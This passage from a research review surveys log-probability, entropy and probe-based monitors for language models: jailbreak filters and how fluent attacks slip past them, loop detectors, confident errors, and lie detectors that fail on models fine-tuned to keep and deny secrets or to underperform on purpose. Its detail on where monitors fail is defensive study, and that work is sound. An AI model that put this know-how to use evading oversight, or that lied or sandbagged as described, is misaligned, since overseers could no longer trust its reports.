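Comparing success rates can also be misleading. In their data, jailbreaks succeeded 13.3 percent of the time without a defence and 11.5 percent with the perplexity filter, but the filter never flagged anything, so it cannot have caused the drop. The difference may reflect random variation between runs, or a separate rule based on token ratios that filtered 803 of the records.

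The other defences did little better on single prompts. Average success rates ranged from 10.7 to 16.0 percent, and each defence made at least one model easier to jailbreak. Like the perplexity filter, several rely on attacks having a recognizable form, such as a compact string at the end of the prompt.

### Adding up small surprises

A detector can be more sensitive than a windowed filter if it adds up evidence from token to token. To test this, Alshaalan and Rodrigues built a benchmark on which whole-prompt perplexity could not work, with 1,012 attack prompts and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to match the perplexities of fluent attacks. Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51 across the six models, but this follows from the matching and does not estimate how the filter would perform on ordinary traffic. The best windowed filter for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91, which means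 that many of the attacks still had surprising passages.

Their own detector uses the entropy at each token of the prompt. It first computes the median and typical spread of entropy over the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions that precede the user's text. It then expresses each user token's entropy as Z, the number of spreads above or below that median, and keeps a running sum:

W = max(0, previous W + Z).

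The detector raises an alarm when the sum W reaches a threshold. In ordinary text, positive and negative values of Z roughly cancel, so W keeps returning to zero. Twenty tokens that are each one spread above the median bring W to 20, although none is unusual alone.

The running sum based on entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91 across six models. It did better than the best windowed filter on four of them, the same on one and worse on one. On Llama-2-7B, the running sum did better with negative log-probabilities (0.918) than with entropy (0.878), so the gain over windowed filters came mainly from adding up the evidence rather than from using entropy.

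High confidence could make this detector flag harmless prompts. If the model were nearly certain of most tokens in the system prompt, the median and spread of their entropy would both be close to zero. With a median of 0.01 and a spread of 0.015, a user token with a modest entropy of 0.5 would be about 33 spreads above the median. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set a minimum for the spread to prevent division by zero, but a very small minimum would not prevent these false alarms. This example applies their formula to hypothetical values, and they report no such failure.

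They also used the detector to decide which prompts to send to a guard model. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2 percent were attacks, this cut calls to the guard model by 17 to 22 percent at the thresholds with the best balance of missed attacks and false alarms. But the guard model never checks any attack that the detector passes.

A running sum can detect an attack only if the individual values it adds show some sign of it. Pratap and colleagues applied one to the harmfulness of successive turns in conversations where the attacker had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. It raised an alarm in 12.1 percent of the successful jailbreaks and in 15.1 percent of the other conversations.

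### Confident repetition in generated text

Log-probability monitors can also check the text a model writes, for example to stop a reasoning model that has gone wrong. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, July 2026) argues that one natural design cannot detect a confident repetition loop, in which the model keeps repeating the same words with near-certainty.

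At each step, the monitor compares the log-probability of the chosen token with its expected value, which is minus the entropy H:

D = log p + H.

It adds up these differences and raises an alarm if the sum leaves a set range. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. The entropy is 0.61, so D is 0.25 if the model picks the first token and −0.59 if it picks the second. Weighted by their probabilities, the two values average exactly zero. This holds for any distribution, as long as the model samples from the one used to compute H. The sum therefore shows whether the sampled tokens are typical of the model's own probabilities, but it doesn't measure the quality of the text.

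When a model is stuck in a loop and nearly certain of each next token, the token's log-probability (log p) and the entropy of the model's prediction (H) are both close to zero, and so is D, the gap between H and −log p. If the repeated token has a probability of 0.999999 and there is one alternative, each repetition adds about 0.000014 to the sum of D, so a thousand repetitions add only 0.014.

Ettifouri and colleagues illustrated the problem with artificial token streams, 100 for each kind of behaviour. The monitor raised an alarm on 63 percent of the healthy streams and 42 percent of the loops. They attribute the detected loops to random variation that carried the sum out of the band.

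Their replacement adds a repetition channel, a score r for how much of the recent text consists of recurring word sequences. A second score, u, rises when entropy jumps above its recent level. The combined alarm score is

a = 0.7r + 0.3u, capped at 1.

In a loop, *r* approaches 1 even if the model is certain of every token. The detector keeps a running sum of how far *a* exceeds a baseline, on a logarithmic scale, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative. It caught all the artificial loops and raised no alarms on the healthy streams.

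This test demonstrates the mechanism but shows little else. The researchers built the loops from verbatim repetition and then tested a detector that measures verbatim repetition, so its perfect result was nearly guaranteed. The 63 and 42 percent figures also depend on how the streams were built, so they can't be used as error rates for a real model.

The results on real text are more modest. Ettifouri and colleagues tested the new detector on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as it answered 100 school mathematics problems, once with 16-bit weights and once with weights compressed to 4 bits. With a poorly chosen baseline of 0.15, the detector flagged 93 to 95 percent of the answers. They then raised the baseline to 0.41, the 90th percentile of the alarm score in healthy answers. With this baseline, the detector caught 46 percent of the 4-bit model's bad answers, and 61 percent of its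 alarms were correct. It still flagged about 20 percent of the good answers, although its nominal limit for false alarms was 5 percent.

At that baseline, entropy cannot trigger the alarm alone. It contributes at most 0.3, so the sum can reach 0.41 only if the text also contains repetition. But some repetition is normal in mathematics, and recurring word sequences covered more than 60 percent of some correct answers.

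Loops were also rare. A severe loop appeared in only one of the 100 answers from the 4-bit model and in none from the 16-bit model. The more common failure was not finishing, as 49 percent of the 4-bit model's wrong answers reached the length limit, compared with 6 percent of its correct ones. Ettifouri and colleagues did not test the repetition channel separately on real answers, so its contribution there is unknown.

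### What rounding can and cannot explain

The formulas show that rounding contributes little to these failures, although none of these studies measured its effect on a filter's decisions. In the 200-token example, the 20 odd tokens account for 120 of the 138 nats. Even if rounding changed the log-probabilities of all 180 ordinary tokens to zero, the whole-prompt perplexity would fall only from 1.99 to 1.82, and the perplexity of the window inside the odd passage would still be 403.

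Real rounding errors are much smaller. Even if the software added the softmax terms in BF16, the whole-prompt perplexity would stay between 1.986 and 2.002, so a fluent attack that passes by a wide margin would also pass with exact arithmetic.

Coarse logits have a larger effect, mainly on surprising tokens. If all ten errors had the same sign, BF16 logits between 16 and 32 could move the perplexity of the window inside the odd passage from 403 to as low as 354 or as high as 459. Errors of mixed sign would partly cancel. Coarse logits can therefore change the decision in either direction for a text near the threshold.

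Rounding could matter more to a filter that looked for unusually predictable text, because BF16 sums can give many such texts the same perplexity. Rounding does not explain why the repetition-loop monitor fails, since that monitor's sum barely changes during a confident loop even in exact arithmetic. Missing data can do far more harm than rounding, for example when a program averages a −9999.0 marker as a real log-probability.

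## Can a system know when to abstain if the model is sure and wrong?

A system can withhold some confident errors, but it misses most of them unless it also withholds many correct answers. A rule that abstains only when confidence is low releases every error the model makes with high confidence. Such errors became much more common after post-training in the open models compared so far. Among very confident answers, token probabilities are still moderately useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Adding classifiers that use the model's internal activations helps further in some tests but not in others.

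### Why raising the threshold may not help

In selective answering, a system defers when an answer's confidence score s is below a threshold, for example by saying that it does not know or by passing the question to a person. A higher threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers, but should also lower selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong.

A rule that abstains when the score falls below a threshold uses no information except the score. If the threshold is 0.95, a wrong answer with a score of 0.97 passes just as a correct one would, and the error goes undetected until someone checks the facts.

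Whether a higher threshold would help depends on how right and wrong answers spread over the scores. Let e be the overall error rate, and let w(s) and r(s) be the shares of wrong and right answers that have the score s. Then

P(wrong | s) = e·w(s) / (e·w(s) + (1 − e)·r(s)).

If w(s) and r(s) are equal at every score, the right-hand side is e, and the score carries no information about correctness. Suppose 1,000 answers score above 0.95, 250 of them are wrong, and right and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores. Raising the threshold until 500 answers remain leaves about 125 wrong ones. The error rate is still about 25 percent, and the system has discarded about 375 correct answers.

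Real scores are usually more informative than that. Huang and colleagues collected confident answers from Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, and withholding the least confident fifth of them raised accuracy by a few percentage points. To withhold 95 percent of the errors, however, a system would also have to withhold 85 percent of Mistral's correct answers and 77 percent of Qwen's.

### Confident errors before and after post-training

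For their main comparison, Huang and colleagues put 22,267 factual questions to five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and to the post-trained version of each. The questions came from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. A program marked an answer as correct if it matched a known name for the right person or thing. Two annotators then checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493.

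The table applies a threshold of 0.95 to the average token probability. The error rates in the last column follow from the published counts.

| Model | Wrong among released, base | Wrong among released, post-trained | Rise in confident errors | Error rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 of 2,475 | 1,366 of 5,499 | 14-fold | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 of 1,935 | 1,768 of 6,908 | 35-fold | 2.6% → 25.6% |
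| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 of 1,444 | 596 of 5,592 | 16-fold | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 of 1,746 | 560 of 5,326 | 10-fold | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 of 2,831 | 2,061 of 8,788 | 20-fold | 3.7% → 23.5% |

Confident correct answers also rose, so the error rate among released answers, which matters more to the people reading them, rose only 3- to 10-fold. The base models were reliable above 0.95 partly because they exceeded that level on so few questions, at most about 13 percent.

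The two versions also received different prompts. The base models saw two sample questions with answers, while the post-trained models saw the question inside their chat template. Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models a prompt with only "Q:" and "A:" around the question to separate the effect of the template from the effect of training.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare prompt |
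|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base versions. But only 51 percent of the increase remained for Mistral, 15 percent for Llama and 34 percent for Qwen. These counts support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the increase. The comparison is also inexact because the bare prompt lacked the two sample questions in the base models' prompt.

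The multiples are rough. Qwen3-8B has a 35-fold rise in the main comparison but a 10-fold rise in the template test, although the models and questions are nominally the same. The direction is consistent, however, and also appears across the training stages of Tülu 3, a series of published checkpoints that starts from Llama-3.1-8B. The base model made 63 confident errors, and the count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The answers stayed about three tokens long throughout, so length cannot explain the rise.

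### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Semantic entropy measures how far several answers to the same question agree in meaning. The system samples, say, ten answers and groups those that mean the same, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count together. A second model usually does the grouping by checking whether each answer implies the other. In a simple version, p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and

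semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Eight answers that name Paris and two that name Lyon have an entropy of 0.50 nats. The entropy is 0 when all ten name the same city, whether that city is Paris or Lyon.

The method therefore suits a model that produces a different made-up answer each time, but it fails when the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If a wrong name has a probability of 0.97, ten independent samples will all contain it 74 percent of the time.

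Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. They resampled confident errors ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The same wrong answer persisted in 68.4 percent of cases for Mistral and 72.3 percent for Qwen, and the correct answer appeared in only about 7 percent of samples for Mistral and 6 percent for Qwen. Raising the temperature to 1 made the wrong answers less stable but hardly improved detection. The AUROC of agreement among samples rose from 0.535 to 0.548 for Mistral and from 0.516 to 0.525 for Qwen.

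### Defences during use and during training

The same researchers tried five defences that need no retraining on four post-trained models. They prompted the model to answer "I do not know" when unsure, asked it to review its answer in a second turn, took a vote among five samples, set a threshold on entropy, and used DoLa, a decoding method that subtracts an earlier layer's prediction from the final one. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, all of them confident.

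Huang and colleagues accepted a defence only if it kept at least 97 percent of the right answers. Within that limit, no defence removed more than 8.3 percent of the confident errors. Even this figure overstates the benefit, since a control run of Mistral without any defence removed 3.7 percent.

The limit of 97 percent strongly affects the result. A stricter entropy rule withheld 42.0 percent of Mistral's confident errors and 16.5 percent of its correct answers. The prompt removed 74.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's confident errors and 34.8 percent of its correct answers. An operator might accept losing that many correct answers if an error is much worse than a missing answer. The review turn was useless on the Tülu model after DPO because the model withdrew or changed nearly every answer, right or wrong.

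Training with the capped preference loss described earlier mainly prevented new confident errors and removed few of the existing ones. Mistral made 1,615 confident errors before preference training, 1,559 after eight passes with the cap, and 2,409 after eight passes of ordinary DPO.

### Errors on facts the model knows

A model may be confidently wrong because it learned something false. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) ruled out this explanation by using only questions that the model could already answer. *HACK* has the broader set of prompts.

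Simhi and colleagues collected six answers to each question, one by greedy decoding and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a fact as known only if all six matched the reference answer. Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each met this standard for about two-thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and about a third of those in Natural Questions, another set of factual questions.

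The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different introduction, such as a request for accuracy or a plea for help from a nervous user. The models now got 3.7 to 13.9 percent of them wrong. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it named the arctic fox when told to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

To check the label "known", the researchers shifted the models' activations in a direction associated with correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known facts but only 5 to 7 percent of those on unknown facts. The models had evidently stored some of the known facts that they got wrong.

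Both studies measured certainty using the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. The threshold for each measure was the value that best separated right from wrong answers. In the broader study, 9 to 43 percent of the errors on known facts were on the confident side of the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. In the earlier study, the range was 10 to 40 percent.

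These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. Under everyday prompts, Mistral-7B got 4.9 percent of the known TriviaQA questions and 9.2 percent of the known Natural Questions wrong. By the probability measure, about 18 percent of the TriviaQA errors and about 40 percent of the Natural Questions errors were confident. Confident errors therefore affected roughly 0.9 percent of the known questions in TriviaQA and 3.6 percent in Natural Questions.

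"Confident" here also includes answers well below near-certainty. In one test by Simhi and colleagues, the best threshold for the first token's probability was only 0.5, and about a fifth of base Mistral's errors exceeded it. For post-trained Mistral, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, so the problem also occurs at high probabilities.

The confident errors recurred across prompts more often than chance would explain. On Natural Questions, the sets of high-probability errors under two prompts overlapped by 26 to 41 percent, compared with 5 to 14 percent for random samples of errors. Overlap is the number of errors common to both sets as a share of all errors in either.

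Abstention rules that rely on sampling or entropy handled errors well on average but did much worse on confident ones. This is partly because Simhi and colleagues selected those errors for their high certainty, while the rules abstain when certainty is low. Classifiers trained on internal activations did better, as their performance dropped much less, and including more confident errors in the training data improved them further.

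### Evidence that token probabilities do help

The results are better when a detector has to sort all of a model's answers, hesitant ones included. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured the entropy H of the first token that carries content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and phrases such as "Answer:". Their score uses the 100 most likely tokens:

first-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100.

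The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if the 100 tokens are equally likely. The evaluation used 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, and post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The main baseline was semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers with the same meaning as the greedy answer. The other baselines were the number of samples with the same wording and the model's confidence when asked to state it as a number.

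| Score | AUROC, PopQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Semantic agreement | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence had the highest AUROC in five of the six combinations of model and question set. Its lead over semantic agreement was statistically significant in only three, so the two scores can fairly be called about equally good, but first-token confidence needs one generated answer instead of eleven. Combining them raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, which suggests that sampling mostly captures uncertainty already measurable at the first token. Gabriel and Wang do not expect first-token confidence to identify false answers that the model gives with high probability, and they recommend adding retrieval or human review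 where such errors matter.

In longer answers, no single token determines the model's answer, so HALT, the time-series detector by Shapiro and colleagues, uses log-probabilities from the whole answer. Its input at each token is the 20 log-probabilities and five quantities derived from them, such as the chosen token's rank and the change in entropy since the previous token. A network with 5 million parameters processes the sequence in both directions, then averages only the 15 percent of positions where its internal response is strongest, so that a short run of uncertain tokens isn't averaged away in a long, predictable answer.

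HALT was trained on about 60,000 labelled responses in four areas, including summaries and question answering, and tested in ten, including mathematics and programming. With log-probabilities from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.56 for response length alone. The order of the log-probabilities mattered, since the best classifier given only averages over each answer had a macro-F1 of 0.430, while HALT scored 0.670. A larger text classifier, trained on the same responses without log-probabilities, scored 0.619.

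HALT did worse than a simpler method on programming tasks, scoring 0.477 against 0.667 for a plain threshold on the entropy of the alternatives. Shapiro and colleagues also tested HALT on three datasets that were not in its training data, using answers that Llama generated. The table gives AUROC, and the values for the other methods come from another paper.

| Detector | SQuAD (questions on a passage) | CoQA (questions in a conversation) | XSUM (news summaries) |
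|---|---|---|---|
| HALT | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| SelfCheckGPT (consistency among samples) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

No detector in the table performs best on all three tasks. The scores also combine confident and hesitant answers, so they don't measure how well HALT works when the model is close to certain of nearly every token.

### What internal activations add

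A probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations, the numbers a model computes in its internal layers. It needs direct access to the model, which commercial interfaces do not provide.

The most relevant test compares right and wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence. Huang and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 of each, all with an average token probability of at least 0.95. For Mistral after ten passes of ordinary DPO, the probes' AUROC was 0.77 in a middle layer and 0.80 near the end of the model. In a smaller sample from the released Mistral model, the entropy of the final output had an AUROC of 0.69. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that the activations contain evidence of error that the output probabilities do not.

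Such a probe can flag an answer as doubtful without revealing the right one. When Mistral was confidently wrong on PopQA, the first token of the correct name had a median rank of 42 in the output. On TriviaQA, which asks about better-known subjects, it was 6.

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) compares probes with the average log-probability of the answer. Some probes use activations from the last token of the response, and others use activations from the tokens that state the answer. The table gives AUROC for Fanar1-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B, in that order.

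| Test | Average log-probability | Probe at the last token | Probe at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.597 / 0.591 / 0.545 | 0.706 / 0.794 / 0.728 | 0.711 / 0.758 / 0.728 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 / 0.774 / 0.806 | 0.739 / 0.812 / 0.810 | 0.783 / 0.781 / 0.796 |
| Mathematics | 0.757 / 0.635 / 0.683 | 0.790 / 0.703 / 0.834 | 0.827 / 0.627 / 0.773 |

The probes did far better than log-probability on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, probably because a widespread falsehood is easy to predict from ordinary text and so has a high log-probability. On TriviaQA the probes added little, and the last-token probe did worse than log-probability for Fanar. The best token position to probe also varied by model. In mathematics, probing the answer tokens worked better for Fanar, but probing the last token worked better for Qwen and Gemma.

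A probe can also detect a problem without predicting its consequences. For *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems and gave them to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their probes told altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98, while the best AUROC from the output probabilities ranged from 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The probes' AUROC was still above 0.91 on kinds of error absent from their training data.

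Yet the same probes had an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.53 when predicting whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong. Every problem in this second test contained a planted error, so a probe trained to find such errors had little basis for ranking one problem above another. The result does not rule out probes trained directly on wrong final answers, which the other two studies used. But it does show that a probe can detect bad input almost perfectly and still be little help in deciding when a system should abstain.

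Goel and colleagues also used their probe to choose among several candidate next steps, keeping the one whose activations looked least like an error. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong, but these are too few cases to establish that the method is safe.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the range of answers in each test. Suppose a set contains 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers. The model is highly confident in 600 of the right ones and 150 of the wrong ones, and within the confident and hesitant groups the score ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance. The AUROC over all answers is 0.725, because most right answers are in the confident group and most wrong ones are not. A system that releases the confident group gets 20 percent of its answers wrong, and no threshold within that group can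 lower this error rate.

The two studies of PopQA and TriviaQA fit this pattern. Huang and colleagues tested the post-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, as did Gabriel and Wang. Gabriel and Wang found that semantic agreement had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 for these models over all answers, so the 0.51 that Huang and colleagues found for semantic entropy probably applies only to the confident range.

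The token that a tool reads matters as well. In a short factual answer, the doubt is mostly at the first token, and averaging dilutes it. If that token has the probability p₁ and the rest of a T-token name is certain, the geometric mean is

p₁^(1/T).

When token probabilities are averaged, a one-token answer needs p₁ = 0.95 to reach a threshold of 0.95, but a five-token name can reach it with p₁ = 0.77. Using only the first token's probability avoids this dilution, but it did not solve the problem among confident answers. When Huang and colleagues withheld the 20 percent of confident answers with the lowest first-token probability, accuracy rose to 77.5 percent for Mistral and 78.9 percent for Qwen, slightly lower than with the average.

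Full sentences lower the average token probability, because words such as "the" or "official" have many plausible alternatives. An early fine-tuned version of Mistral answered in sentences of about 11 tokens and made only 13 errors with an average probability of 0.95 or more. At 0.80 or more, it made 1,473 errors, compared with 1,341 for its base model. A threshold chosen for one style of answer can therefore fail after an update that changes only the style. When a response includes written reasoning, the final label nearly always has a probability close to 1, so any useful sign of uncertainty is earlier in the text.

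Zhou and colleagues took questions that models usually answered correctly and added a misleading passage written by another model. On many of these questions, the models then gave mostly wrong answers, while their measured uncertainty stayed low or fell. The researchers measured uncertainty as K / Σ(a + 1), where the sum runs over the K largest logits a. Adding the same amount to every logit changes this measure but not the probabilities, so the drop does not prove that the token probabilities rose. If they did rise, the false passage would make a confidence-based rule more likely to release an answer. The researchers propose combining probes with checks on the retrieved text.

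## Can the probability of a yes-or-no answer reveal a lie or an error?

The probability of a yes-or-no answer can help reveal a lie or an error, even when the model is nearly certain. A lie detector that uses these probabilities works moderately well when a prompt tells the model to lie about facts, but it does little better than chance on some other lies, including lies that models learned to tell in training. When a model judges whether an answer is correct, the probability of its verdict ranks answers much better than the verdict itself does, although most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

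### How the 2023 lie detector works

Pacchiardi and colleagues count a false statement as a lie only if the model answers the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt, which excludes honest mistakes. To check a suspect statement, their detector works as follows:

1. Add one fixed yes-or-no question to the conversation, directly after the statement.
2. Record d = log P(yes) − log P(no) for the model's next token.
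3. Return the conversation to the suspect statement, and repeat the first two steps with the next question until the list of 48 is finished.
4. Combine the 48 differences in a logistic regression:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢdᵢ))),

where the constant b and the weights wᵢ come from labelled examples. Returning to the same point each time keeps the answer to one question from influencing the next.

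Of the 48 questions, 24 concern lying, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie. Ten are factual, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia. The other 14 have no clear right answer and include a request to pick "yes" or "no" at random and a question in an invented language. A skilled liar could answer the factual questions correctly to avoid suspicion, but would find it harder to tell which answer to a meaningless question looks honest. Asking GPT-3.5 whether it had just lied was useless because it never admitted to lying.

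The researchers collected 1,280 lies and 1,280 truthful answers from GPT-3.5, trained the detector on 70 percent of them, and applied it unchanged to other situations. When the detector used only the printed "yes" or "no" answers, its AUROC was above 0.99 on new topics and between 0.94 and 1.00 on four versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned to lie. In role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to do so, such as selling a dog breed with health problems, the AUROC was 0.76. When the model agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing.

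### What the log-probabilities add

Pacchiardi and colleagues also trained separate detectors for each group of questions, once on printed answers and once on log-probability differences. The table gives the AUROC of both versions on the harder tests, with printed answers first.

| Test | Questions about lying | Factual questions | Ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies about one topic only | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
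| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.81 |
| Agreeing with a wrong suggestion | 0.46 → 0.73 | 0.44 → 0.77 | 0.57 → 0.53 |
| Other models, prompted to lie | 0.82 → 0.91 | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| Models fine-tuned to lie | 0.88 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.92 |

Across all ten tests and three groups of questions, log-probabilities did better than printed answers in 19 of 30 comparisons, tied in eight and did worse in three. The ties came from tests on which printed answers were already almost perfect.

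Suppose the probability of "yes" to one question is 0.1 after a truthful statement and 0.3 after a lie. The most likely answer is "no" both times, so a detector that uses only the text can't tell the two cases apart. But the log-probability difference between "yes" and "no" rises from −2.20 to −0.85, and the regression can combine many such shifts across questions.

The shifts seem to reflect how likely the model is to go on lying. Across varied prompts, the detector's score correlated strongly with the share of lies in the model's later answers (r = 0.84 to 0.96). When the researchers replaced a truthful model's correct answer with a false one, the score stayed low. The detector can therefore falsely flag a model that has been told to lie but has not yet lied, and can miss a lie if the model is then told to be truthful.

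### How near-certainty can hide the shifts

The same shift can occur when the model is nearly certain of "no". If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.000001 to 0.0000039, the log-probability difference rises by 1.35, as in the example above. A detector that receives both log-probabilities can use this shift, but if it receives only the probability of "no", its input falls only from 0.999999 to 0.999996.

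A detector cannot measure the shift if the interface leaves out the less likely answer. Suppose "no" has a log-probability of almost 0, while "yes" has −20 after a truthful statement and −18 after a lie. If the interface lists 20 tokens and the last is at −16, "yes" is missing both times, and the list shows only that its value is at most −16. Substituting −16 in both cases removes the shift. If the last listed value changes between conversations, substituting it adds a shift unrelated to "yes".

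Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a user without access to log-probabilities might estimate them by sampling the answer many times, but they did not test this. At a probability of 0.000001, "yes" would appear on average once in a million samples, and the detector needs an estimate for each of 48 questions. Sampling could therefore replace log-probabilities only for questions where neither "yes" nor "no" is extremely unlikely.

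Coarse logits are a smaller problem, since they change each difference by at most about 0.125, and the errors partly cancel over 48 questions. None of these calculations helps if the probabilities of a model's answers do not depend on whether it has lied, and tests on newer models suggest that this happens with some kinds of lie.

### Tests on newer models

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, retested the method at the UK's AI Security Institute on open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They used 50 follow-up questions and trained a new classifier for each model on true and false answers to science questions. They set the threshold, which the 2023 study had left open, so that the detector would flag 1 percent of ordinary replies.

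Their main test used trivia questions that the models could answer, with 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which guessing gives 0.5. The log-probability detector had a median of 0.81 across 29 models, ranging from 0.74 to 0.94. If the false-alarm rate in the test was also 1 percent, a balanced accuracy of 0.81 means the detector caught 63 percent of the lies.

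The detector tended to work better on more capable models, so greater capability alone had not made it obsolete. But the researchers could not train it on models whose reasoning they could not turn off, such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The detector needs an immediate "yes" or "no", and a model that reasons first may settle the answer before it reaches that token. The detector also cannot run on the commercial models that always reason, because they return no log-probabilities.

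The log-probability detector did much worse on models trained to keep a secret. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some assumed the user was a woman, for example, and others deliberately failed mathematics questions in English. The models mentioned the secret in their written reasoning but denied it in their replies. The detector's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50, and its AUROC from 0.93 to 0.62.

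Fine-tuning was probably not the only cause. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt, without fine-tuning, the detector's balanced accuracy was still only 0.51 and its AUROC 0.65 to 0.70. The detector's training on false answers to science questions did not carry over to denials of a secret.

A further comparison suggests that saturated output probabilities were not the main obstacle on ordinary prompted lies. When the researchers replaced the log-probability differences with internal activations at the same answer tokens, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.76, and the activations did worse for 17 of 20 models. The result is not conclusive, because activations contain far more numbers than the 50 differences, and a classifier may need more examples to use them well.

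Earlier evidence from Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. Cooney and colleagues report that both the log-probability detector and activation probes performed near chance in many of its settings. They also question some of its labels. In one setting, where a model may give wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful, an automated check disagreed with the reference answer in 34 percent of the samples labelled as lies. Labelling errors may therefore explain some of the poor results.

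The best detector on the secret-keeping models was another language model that read their reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. They conclude that current detectors can contribute to a wider audit but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. Even for an audit, the log-probability detector requires an open model with reasoning turned off.

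### Asking the model whether it lied

A simpler approach is to ask a model whether a response is a lie and read the probability of its answer. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to answer with a single token, A for a lie and B for the truth. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including false statements under pressure, pretended inability and misleading explanations.

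Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it was 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Training on claims of being unable to draw text pictures helped the detector recognise deliberately bad chess moves, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suspect that the detectors learned surface features of each setting. The labels were also uncertain, since about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

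Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, reached 0.98 to 0.99 without any training for the task. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. For this task, a capable model judging a transcript can be more useful than a small model with a specially trained answer token. But some of the lies were easy to detect because the transcript included the instruction to lie.

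### What a guard model's confidence measures

Guard models also give one-word verdicts, and a tool can turn the two possible words into a score:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)),

where z is the logit of each word. All other tokens drop out, so the score depends only on the difference between the two logits. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, a study presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, applied this formula to nine open guard models and 12 datasets.

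Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on a test set of prompts with 90 to 100 percent confidence. Average calibration errors across models ranged from 14.4 to 28.5 percentage points for prompts and from 11.4 to 28.0 points for replies. Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the reply. WildGuard's error was 9.2 points on replies from Qwen and 37.3 points on replies from Koala, an early open chatbot.

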